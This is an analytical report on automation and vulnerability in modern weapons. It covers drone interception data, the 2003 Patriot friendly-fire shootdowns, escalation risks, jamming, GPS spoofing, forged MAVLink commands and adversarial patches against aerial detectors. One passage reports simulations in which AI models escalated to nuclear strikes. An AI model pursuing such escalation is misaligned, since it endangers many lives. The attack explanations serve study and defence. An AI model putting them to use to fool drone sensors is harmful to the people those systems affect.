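The October and late-November figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. In that late-November week, jet-powered drones made up nearly 60% of launches but almost 80% of the drones that got past the defences (255 jets and roughly 70 others), according to Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). The missile rate comes from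 the Kyiv Post's analysis of Air Force data, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

All these numbers come from one side in a war, and that side has reasons to look effective to its public and its allies. An aviation expert quoted in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) puts the rate for conventional drones at 95–99%, above the General Staff's own figures. The official counts combine drones that crews shot down with drones they jammed, and some of the targets were unarmed decoys. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) points out that the General Staff claimed to have stopped 7,225 of 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas but did not break down the total by the weapons used to stop them. The rates therefore cannot show whether automated interceptors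 do better than human pilots.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Attack drones with terminal guidance divide the work between operator and software in a similar way. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian pilot and a drone shortly before impact. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes how "target lock" works. The operator marks a target on the video feed. The drone's software then follows the marked object from frame to frame and corrects the course, even if the link fails.

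Drones can lose their signal for reasons other than jamming. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone, communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite. Some drones can also navigate to the area on their own by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that all the systems now in the field largely keep a human in the loop. Drones that continue towards a target their operator selected count as semi-autonomous under the US directive, as do fire-and-forget missiles. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, is harder to classify. Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically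 when they detected their targets. Humans had chosen the air bases and the kind of aircraft. Under the directive, those drones were semi-autonomous if humans had also chosen each aircraft or a specific group of them, and autonomous if they had not.

Losing the link in the last seconds before a strike can also endanger civilians. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from a lorry, it will strike 20 seconds later. In that time the lorry could pull up beside a bus queue. A pilot with a working link could turn the drone away, but terminal guidance that only follows the lorry would continue. The software may also switch to a similar vehicle if smoke or a tree briefly hides the target.

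Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the ministry's count for 2026. It also describes the ministry's large trials, in which each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. The tenfold rise in strikes shows that units are using the software more often, but it does not measure how often the drones hit a target or whether they hit the right vehicle.

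### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best public record of what happens when crews rely on an automatic weapon comes from the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Patriot missile system was used to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radars. It engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

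In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq had begun its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

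The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which named eight contributory factors. Several concerned the computer's classification of the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered models from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit may have given no warning of it. A simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used might still have identified the jet, but the battery had not loaded the code.

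The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had to reach headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

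According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators blamed the misidentification on the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted them among the causes, because they were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled.

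**The F/A-18.** Commanders responded by allowing batteries to stay in automatic mode only if they kept their launchers on standby, so that officers could check again before any shot. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion's defence told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

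Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on important points. In that version, two batteries and the command centre mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. Each one's report made the others more confident, but their agreement was weak evidence because Patriot radars can share the same errors.

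The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley thought unfair. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Yet *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a press report on the same investigation, says that soldiers violated standard launch procedures but does not specify which ones. Hawley, who had studied the incidents for the Army, better explains how an order to prepare could lead to a launch. The public summary does not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

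The Defense Science Board looked for system-wide causes to explain why it happened twice. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence systems shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, there were only nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

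Patriot's record is another example of the base-rate problem. It shot down friendly aircraft on two of 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which is a low error rate by most standards. But it engaged only 11 targets in all, so almost one in five was friendly.

The board recommended repairing the IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already found that 12 years of training against ballistic missiles had let other tracking skills decay. In Hawley's view, an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the crew is formally in control. The Army changed its procedures and began to train crews on similar incidents, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests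 of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

Friendly-fire losses have continued. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely.

### Escalation between automatic systems

The pilots in these cases were allies, and their governments did not retaliate. A mistaken shot at a rival's aircraft during a crisis could start a war.

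Suppose two hostile fleets have ships that automatically return fire within ten seconds. A false track causes one ship to launch missiles. The other ship detects them and fires back, and the exchange continues. If an officer needs a minute to establish that the original track was false, each side will have fired three times by then. The finding comes too late to help because the ships are now responding to real missiles.

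This danger comes mainly from automatic counterattack. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the enemy little reason to retaliate, unless it hits a crewed aircraft by mistake. The Patriot record gives a rough idea of how often that might happen. In 2003 about 60 batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 30 days, or one for every 900 days of operation by a single battery. At that rate, two rivals that each kept 60 batteries on alert could expect a mistaken shootdown about once a week. Fewer aircraft in the air or better identification friend or foe (IFF) would make such errors rarer, but the chance of at least one would still grow as a crisis continued.

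In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the predictions people make about military AI. In a war, no authority can switch off both sides' weapons the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

Human delay did help in September 1983. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, the Soviet Union was on alert after shooting down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Just after midnight on 26 September, its satellite warning system, Oko, reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and he knew that the system was new, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered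 the warnings.

Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have held back even if he had passed the warning on as genuine. But the case does show the value of knowledge from outside the machine, since Oko's data contained nothing about how a sensible enemy would begin a war. Petrov also had minutes to think, because a missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach Russia, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute.

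Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes further ways machine speed could make a crisis worse. A government that fears a sudden attack by autonomous weapons may strike first. Leaders may have no time to send messages or consider a diplomatic solution. And if one side reduces its attacks to show restraint, weapons programmed to exploit every opening may respond by advancing.

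RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame that Yuna Wong, one of its designers, describes in *The Serious Side of Gaming* (RAND, 2020). In the scenario, a dominant China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. The simulated fighting killed people, though the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only one another while nobody much cared. The first deaths "really raised the temperature". Wong says the machines escalated in ways the humans had not expected and could not manage.

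According to RAND, the players also switched systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. Handing control to a machine can work as a threat because it makes backing down harder, but that also makes a mistake harder to undo. The signal is weak if the enemy cannot see the autonomy setting.

A wargame can reveal possibilities its designers had not considered, such as this use of autonomy as a signal, but it cannot show how likely they are. RAND called its report exploratory. The machines in a game about future weapons behave as the designers' rules allow, and the players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that most wargames have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables for statistical conclusions, and that games push players to act where real governments might wait.

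League and Dawson's own experiment illustrates how much a simulation's design can matter. They had AI models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The states avoided war in the first version, and again after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. In earlier simulations by another researcher, AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of runs, which some analysts attributed to the models or their training data. League and Dawson suspect that the goals written into the game may be responsible, but they cannot tell from only a few runs of each version. They propose running a single scenario several hundred times with one model, varying the goals and the available moves separately.

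## Attacks on radio links and satellite navigation

Most drones and ground robots depend on two radio signals. One is the link to the ground control station, the computer and radio an operator uses to command the machine and watch its video. The other comes from navigation satellites and gives the machine its position. Both signals travel through open air, so an enemy can listen to them, drown them out or imitate them without touching the machine. Soldiers call this electronic warfare.

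*AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026) lists six categories of attack on drones. The table matches each to the security aim it mainly violates.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Aim mainly violated |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Listens to video, position reports or commands | Confidentiality |
| Jamming | Drowns the signal in noise | Availability |
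| Message deletion | Stops chosen messages from arriving | Availability |
| Message injection | Inserts false commands or reports into the link | Integrity |
| Spoofing | Imitates a genuine sender, such as a satellite | Integrity |
| Onboard attack | Tampers with the machine's own software or hardware | Any of the three |

Attackers can combine jamming and spoofing. Jamming the operator's link may leave a drone flying on satellite navigation alone, which makes spoofing more damaging because the operator can no longer correct the drone's course.

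### Interception

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from US Predator drones using a $26 program sold for capturing satellite downloads. US forces had found the footage on captured laptops. The drones sent the video unencrypted, and the Pentagon had known about the weakness since its operations over Bosnia in the 1990s. Officials said they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone. The footage is therefore evidence only of a breach of confidentiality, but militants who saw their own location on the live video could tell they were being watched and leave.

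Encryption solves this problem, but every aircraft and ground receiver needs compatible equipment and the current key, including the receivers of allied troops who watch the same video. Adoption was slow, and in October 2012 Wired reported that only 30% to 50% of American Predators and Reapers were using fully encrypted transmissions.

In Ukraine, small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles, also transmitted video that outsiders could watch. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 soldiers, engineers and officials from Ukraine and Australia. One explained that anyone who knew the frequency of an analogue video link could tune a portable receiver to it, watch the picture and see which target the drone was heading for. Newer digital links make this much harder.

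Encryption can also fail without its users noticing. In the 2023 report *Meatgrinder*, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, land-warfare researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, describe a Russian headquarters that warned its units of an artillery strike after Ukrainian troops had requested it over radios with 256-bit encryption. The Ukrainian officers concluded that Russia was decrypting the radios almost in real time. They may be right, but nobody has publicly shown a way to break a sound cipher of that strength. A captured radio that still held the keys, or a badly configured one, would explain the warning equally well.

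Encryption does not hide the fact that a radio is transmitting. Receivers at several points can locate the source, and Watling and Reynolds estimate that 20 to 30 minutes pass between such a detection and Russian artillery fire. A drone pilot who stays in one place for an hour is therefore at risk even if the enemy never sees the video.

### Jamming the operator's link

A jammer only has to be stronger than the operator at one place, the drone's receiver. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. With similar antennas, the comparison is:

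jamming ÷ operator's signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose a drone's operator and a jammer are 10 km apart and transmit with equal power. When the drone is halfway between them, it receives both signals at equal strength. When it is 9 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer, the jamming is 81 times stronger than the operator's signal. An attacking drone flies away from its operator and often towards the enemy's jammers, which is why the link often fails just before impact.

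The usual defence is *frequency hopping*. The drone and its ground station change channel many times a second, in an order that the enemy does not know. A jammer can either block a few channels and miss most of the messages, or spread its power thinly over all the channels. If the jammer in the example has to cover 100 channels, its advantage at 1 km falls from 81 to 0.81, so the operator's signal is once more slightly stronger than the jamming. At 500 metres, however, the jamming is still more than three times as strong as the signal. Hopping lets the drone get closer to the jammer before it loses the link, but it requires more expensive radios and a larger share of a crowded spectrum.

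Ukrainian and Russian drone makers have also moved their links to new frequencies. According to Molloy, the range of frequencies in use widened so much between 2024 and 2025 that jamming units needed far more equipment, and jamming coverage along the front still has gaps. Some drones now carry ordinary Ukrainian SIM cards, which let operators steer them through the mobile phone network. Blocking that link also blocks the phones of everyone nearby.

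Jamming can also harm the side that uses it. A jammer reveals its location whenever it is on. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that by August 2025 Russian forces were systematically finding Ukrainian jamming positions and striking them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. A jammer can also cut off friendly drones. Coordinating jamming with friendly flights reduces this problem, but Watling and Reynolds (2023) found that Russian crews had little interest in doing so.

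### Fibre-optic drones

A pilot can avoid jamming altogether by controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The cable carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, so the enemy has no radio control signal to jam or intercept. Because the pilot steers using the video, the drone can also do without satellite navigation.

The cable has its own drawbacks. According to Qubit's Hungarian article *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében*, it reaches up to 20 km and costs up to $500, which can be more than the drone itself, and carrying the spool leaves less room for explosives. The cable can also snag or snap, and it leads back to the launch site. Qubit reports that Ukrainian units have followed cables to Russian drone bases and destroyed the bases with rockets.

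Watling saw Russia using fibre-optic drones, among other weapons, against jamming positions. Because these drones are immune to jamming, they are well suited to destroying jammers, after which cheaper radio-controlled drones can follow. Qubit calls the technology a dead end, but this use suggests otherwise, and Qubit gives no sources for its claims.

### False commands

An attacker who can make a drone accept false commands may be able to land it or change its route. Encryption alone does not always prevent this, since the attacker can record an encrypted command and replay it later. The drone also needs *authentication*, a way of checking that a message is recent and comes from its operator.

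Many small drones lack this protection by default. MAVLink, an open protocol that many civilian and some military drones use, defines the messages that pass between an autopilot and a ground control station. Each message contains a number that identifies the sender and a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents that lets the receiver detect accidental damage. An attacker can copy the sender's number and calculate a correct checksum for a false message. If the radio link has no protection of its own, the autopilot cannot distinguish an attacker's message from the operator's.

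The protocol's second version offers optional signatures. The sender computes a 48-bit code from the message, the time and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects any message whose code does not match. A random guess has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of matching, and the time stamp allows the receiver to reject replayed messages. The signature adds 13 bytes to each message, which lengthens the "heartbeat", a short message that confirms the link is alive, from 21 bytes to 34, or by about 60%.

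Managing signing keys is harder than sending the extra bytes that signatures add. A unit that flies hundreds of drones a week must load a key into each one, and if they all share a key, the enemy can extract it from a single wreck. A mistake with the keys can also lock out the legitimate operator, which helps explain why designers leave signing off by default. Signatures also do not encrypt messages or protect them from jamming.

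According to Watling and Reynolds, by 2023 most Russian line infantry platoons had counter-drone equipment, which usually included directional jammers and antennas for hijacking drones. They do not report how often hijacking succeeded. They also describe Russian equipment that imitates ground control stations or fills Ukrainian screens with false drones. A crew that reacts to false drones may waste interceptors or reveal its position.

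### Why satellite navigation is fragile

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time that signals take to reach it from satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own orbit, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs at least four satellites because it has to calculate four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. An error of a millionth of a second in the measured travel time changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

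American GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth. A typical receiver on the ground collects only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts from a satellite's signal, which is weaker than the background noise. The receiver can detect the signal only by matching it against a known pattern. A transmitter 20 km away is a thousand times closer than the satellite, so at equal power its signal arrives a million times stronger. This makes GPS easy to jam over a wide area.

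Spoofing is possible because civil navigation signals for a long time carried no proof of origin. Their format is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone build a transmitter that imitates them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh et al., 2025) calls GPS spoofing easy because the false signal only needs to be stronger than the real one. A stronger signal may be enough to confuse a receiver, but steering a particular drone to a chosen place is much harder, since the attacker must also know where the drone is and keep the false signals consistent as it moves.

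### How a false position leads a drone astray

An autopilot compares the position from its receiver with the planned route and steers to remove any difference. If a spoofer shifts the reported position, the autopilot corrects an error that does not exist:

real position = planned position − false shift

If the false position drifts east at 1 metre per second, the autopilot steers west to compensate. After five minutes the drone is 300 metres west of its route, but the operator's map shows it on course, and the engine, battery and link are all normal. Software that combines satellite positions with motion-sensor data, using the same predict-and-correct method as radar tracking, may reject a sudden jump but accept a slow drift.

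If the drone is on a surveillance flight, it also records the wrong location for everything it observes. Its software may correctly identify a rocket launcher but report coordinates 300 metres away, where there could be a block of flats.

In a demonstration at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his team at the University of Texas transmitted false GPS signals at a small hovering helicopter drone from about 620 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over to keep it from hitting the ground. The following year the team led a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean while its bridge display showed it on its planned route.

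The tests used real signals and real vehicles, so they show that spoofing can work. They are weaker evidence of how well it would work in war, because the drone used an ordinary civil receiver and was hovering, and the team knew exactly where it was. The team also did not take over the radio link, so the safety pilot was able to save the aircraft.

The most famous alleged case of GPS spoofing against a drone involves an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American surveillance drone that Iran showed almost intact on television in December 2011. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's link and then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

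Shrestha and colleagues present the spoofing as fact, while Khanfor and colleagues write more carefully of a "reported military drone capture attributed to navigation deception". The caution is justified because military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals that an enemy cannot easily imitate, and a drone of this kind would normally also have motion sensors to navigate by. Jamming might have forced the receiver back onto the civil signal, but nobody outside the programme has shown that the RQ-170 worked that way. The intact airframe proves that the drone came down gently, but a malfunctioning aircraft can do that too. Neither government has published flight data that would show whether the drone was spoofed.

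GPS interference was also suspected in a 2012 crash in South Korea, when an S-100 drone on a test flight hit its own control vehicle, killing one person and injuring two. Shrestha and colleagues write that the military reportedly investigated whether North Korean interference was to blame.

### Interference in Ukraine, the Baltic and the Gulf

Both sides in Ukraine routinely jam and spoof satellite navigation. According to Watling and Reynolds, Russia had about one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front in 2023, compared with a much denser concentration in the Donbas the year before. Ukraine uses spoofing against Shahed attack drones. On the night of 25–26 November 2024, its air force counted 188 drones, of which 76 were shot down, about 95 disappeared from radar and five flew towards Belarus. Ukraine attributed many of the disappearances to electronic warfare, but radar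 cannot show whether a missing drone followed a false position, broke down, or was a decoy that ran out of fuel.

The interference reaches far beyond the front. Poland recorded 2,732 cases of jamming or spoofing in January 2025, and Lithuania 1,185. Researchers led from Gdynia Maritime University traced some of the Baltic interference to coastal sites in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave between the two countries. The interference may be meant to harass neighbours, but Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist quoted in RUSI's *How GPS warfare is playing havoc with civilian life* (2024), thinks the main motive is to protect military targets from drones and guided weapons. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because a signal that protects a naval base also reaches the airliners above it.

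The maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships a day with disrupted positions in the Gulf during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. On 17 June the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz. The United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, although interference was an obvious possible cause. An uncrewed patrol boat needs another sensor to catch position errors that a crew can notice by looking out of the window.

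### What RUSI's loss figures measure

Many claims about drone losses to jamming go back to a few figures from RUSI. The best known is that Ukraine loses 10,000 drones a month. Qubit repeated this in 2026, in the present tense, and added that the losses were mainly due to jamming.

The original claim, in Watling and Reynolds's *Meatgrinder* (May 2023), was only that Russian interference with navigation was "contributing to" losses of about 10,000 drones a month. They cite interviews with an officer of the Ukrainian General Staff, a Ukrainian drone specialist and an assessment officer from one of Ukraine's partners. RUSI's summary of *Meatgrinder* gives the number alongside the findings on electronic warfare but doesn't state what share of the losses jamming caused. Watling used the number to illustrate "the level of equipment that both sides are going through" when speaking to reporters, according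 to Breaking Defense's *Write algorithms, wage EW, share data*. The total would include drones that were shot down, crashed or wore out.

It is also out of date. Molloy estimates that Ukrainian forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Most of these were probably one-way attack drones, which are lost even when they succeed, so a monthly loss total is now a poor measure of jamming.

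Watling wrote in The Spectator that 90% of the Ukrainian drones flown before July 2022 were lost, "mainly to electronic warfare". The figure comes from research for RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, which covers the first five months of the invasion. Small quadcopters lasted three flights on average and fixed-wing drones six. If the risk was the same each time, a quadcopter had a one-in-three chance of being lost on any flight. Watling adds that a drone could also return safely without having found anything, because jamming had disrupted its sensors or navigation. Ukraine coped by flying many cheap drones, which were not worth the effort of stopping one by one.

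RUSI's third set of figures covers GMLRS, truck-launched rockets that steer by satellite and motion sensors. According to Ukrainian armed forces data reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, their hit rate fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023–24 and "often" about 8% in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) omits the "often". A fall from 70% to 8% raises the number of rockets needed per hit from between one and two to 12 or 13. Jamming played a significant part, but the data do not separate its effect from those of inaccurate target coordinates and Russian air defences, which learned to shoot the rockets down.

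RUSI's researchers have unusual access to Ukrainian units, and much of this information is available nowhere else. But Watling and Reynolds, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, call their account of 2024 "a series of field notes" rather than an academic study. Loss rates also change quickly. The Australian Army Research Centre observes that drones have often seemed decisive for a time, until jamming and other countermeasures made them less effective.

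### Protecting or replacing satellite navigation

*Signed signals* are a defence against spoofing. In July 2025 Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, began an operational service that authenticates its civil navigation messages. Each satellite sends a code along with its data and releases the key only later, so a forger cannot calculate the code in time. The receiver has to wait for the key and needs a roughly correct clock. An attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which distorts the distances the receiver measures without altering the message. GPS has no equivalent civil service yet, though the United States launched a satellite in August 2025 to test one. Military encryption gives stronger protection, but armies are reluctant to put secret keys into cheap drones that will fall into enemy hands.

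*Adaptive antennas* help against both jamming and spoofing. The receiver combines the signals from several antenna elements so that it picks up almost nothing from chosen directions. An antenna with *n* elements can typically block *n* − 1 sources, so four elements can block three jammers. Wrecked Shaheds show that Russia has moved from 4 elements to 8 and then 16. Defenders respond by placing more jammers in more locations. Each extra element also adds to the drone's cost, weight and power use.

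*Inertial navigation* needs no outside signal at all. Motion sensors measure acceleration and turning, and software adds up the movements from a known starting point. Any error adds up as well. If a sensor has a constant error *b*, the position error after time *t* is roughly:

position error = ½ × b × t²

If a drone's accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, its estimated position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Better sensors drift far less, but they can cost more than a small drone.

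*Visual navigation* corrects the drift by matching camera images to stored satellite maps. It works best over roads, rivers and buildings, and poorly over open sea, fresh snow or cloud. Shelling can also change the landscape so much that it no longer matches the map. The drone needs a good camera, a processor and up-to-date images, and an enemy can try to deceive the camera.

The most complete defence is to let the drone navigate and finish its task without any outside signal, but then, as with terminal guidance, the operator can no longer call off the attack.

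## Deceiving sensors and AI models

A drone that navigates without outside signals still relies on its camera, and an enemy with no access to the drone's computer can deceive the software that interprets the camera's images. Paint, plywood, a printed sheet or a sign may be enough, because the attacker controls part of the scene the camera films. Attackers can also corrupt the examples from which a model learns.

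### Why a picture can mislead a model

Engineers train a recognition model to label example pictures correctly, but the training does not force it to use the features people use, such as wheels and windows. The model may instead rely on textures or colours that a person would ignore. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to exploit this reliance.

Tiny changes to an image can alter a model's output because they add up across pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.02 or −0.02 and adds the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. With the usual conversion from totals to confidence, this can lower a score from 0.88 to 0.50. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who knows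 a network's weights can still calculate which changes lower its score. Researchers call this a *white-box* attack. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker does not know the weights and often designs the changes on a different model, hoping that they also work on the target.

An attacker in the field cannot edit the drone's pixels and has to place a pattern in the scene instead. The aim is then:

best pattern = the printable p that minimises E[c(s, p, v)]

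Here p is the pattern, s is a scene, such as a lorry on a road, and v is the viewing conditions, including distance, angle and light. The value c is the detector's confidence that the lorry is there. E is the average over many scenes and conditions, which the attacker needs because nobody can know in advance which view the drone will get.

A large fall in a detector's average confidence does not necessarily mean that it misses the target. Suppose a detector is 0.9 confident of a lorry in each of five views. Pattern A lowers its confidence to 0.1 in one view only, for an average of 0.74. Pattern B lowers it to 0.5 in all five. The formula ranks B higher because its average is lower, but if the detector reports anything above 0.4, A hides the lorry in one view and B in none.

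Patterns that work on a screen often fail outdoors because printing and distance remove much of what the attacker designed. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) included three physical limits in their calculation: a printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, a vehicle has only so much flat surface, and a camera high above it blurs fine detail. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide.

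Requiring a pattern to work in every view reduces the attacker's success even more. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 test images, and every one succeeded, but a single pattern designed for all vehicles and altitudes succeeded on 42% of the same images. An attacker in the field needs a pattern that works across views, so pictures of a pattern hiding a vehicle from a detector are weak evidence of a practical threat unless the same pattern also works on other images.

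### Decoys and camouflage

Decoys are older than machine vision, and using them requires no knowledge of the enemy's software. After NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, a US Air Force team searched the ground and found 14 destroyed tanks, according to a report obtained by Newsweek. NATO had claimed about 120 during the war, and its later review confirmed hits on 93. Serbian forces used decoys widely, but they also hid real tanks and could have removed wrecks, so decoys explain only part of the difference.

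In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden replicas of Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukrainian officials supplied the figure. Russian drones had filmed the replicas, but the article does not establish whether software or a human analyst mistook them for launchers.

A decoy can be useful even if it fools a detector only some of the time. Suppose an army has 10 launchers and 30 decoys, and the enemy's software labels 90% of the launchers and 30% of the decoys as launchers. The software will report 18 launchers, nine of which are decoys, so half the missiles fired at them will be wasted.

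Camouflage can work simply by being unlike anything in the training data. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a person detector. Engineers spent six days training it on Marines walking around nearby. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the detector missed all eight. This is an anecdote about one early system, but the failure resembles Maven's trouble with tanks that had lost their turrets.

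### Printed patterns against aerial detectors

Tests of printed patterns against aerial cameras have given mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues used a simulator to test a roof decal against a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle. Seen from nearly overhead, the decal succeeded in 69% of cases at altitudes of 19–30 metres but in under 4% at 50–63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees from the vertical. The decal hardly affected ordinary box-drawing detectors, with a success rate at most 2.6 percentage points above that of a control decal of the same size.

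The team then printed the decal, put it on two toy vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. In the 21 pairs of photographs within that range, the decal never hid a vehicle from the detector. Even with a true success rate of 13.3%, 21 straight failures would happen about one time in 20. The simulated rate for similar views was lower, at 12.1%, so the test was too small to show that printing had weakened the decal. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against treating the test as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

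*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares a pattern on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. When the researchers pasted them into images, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof pattern by 73%. In outdoor tests with three real cars, the roof pattern did better. At a side street filmed from about 40 metres up, it lowered confidence by 66–80%, against 25–57% for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof pattern stays aligned with the car, while small errors in placing the strips weaken their effect.

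In a car park filmed by a drone at about 60 metres, the roof pattern lowered the detector's confidence by 25% to 79%, depending on the car and the light. These outdoor figures do not give the share of cars the detector missed. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 would hide a car from a system that reports everything above 0.5, but not from one with a threshold of 0.25. Woo and Lee's table of these results also credits a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than Woo and Lee's paper.

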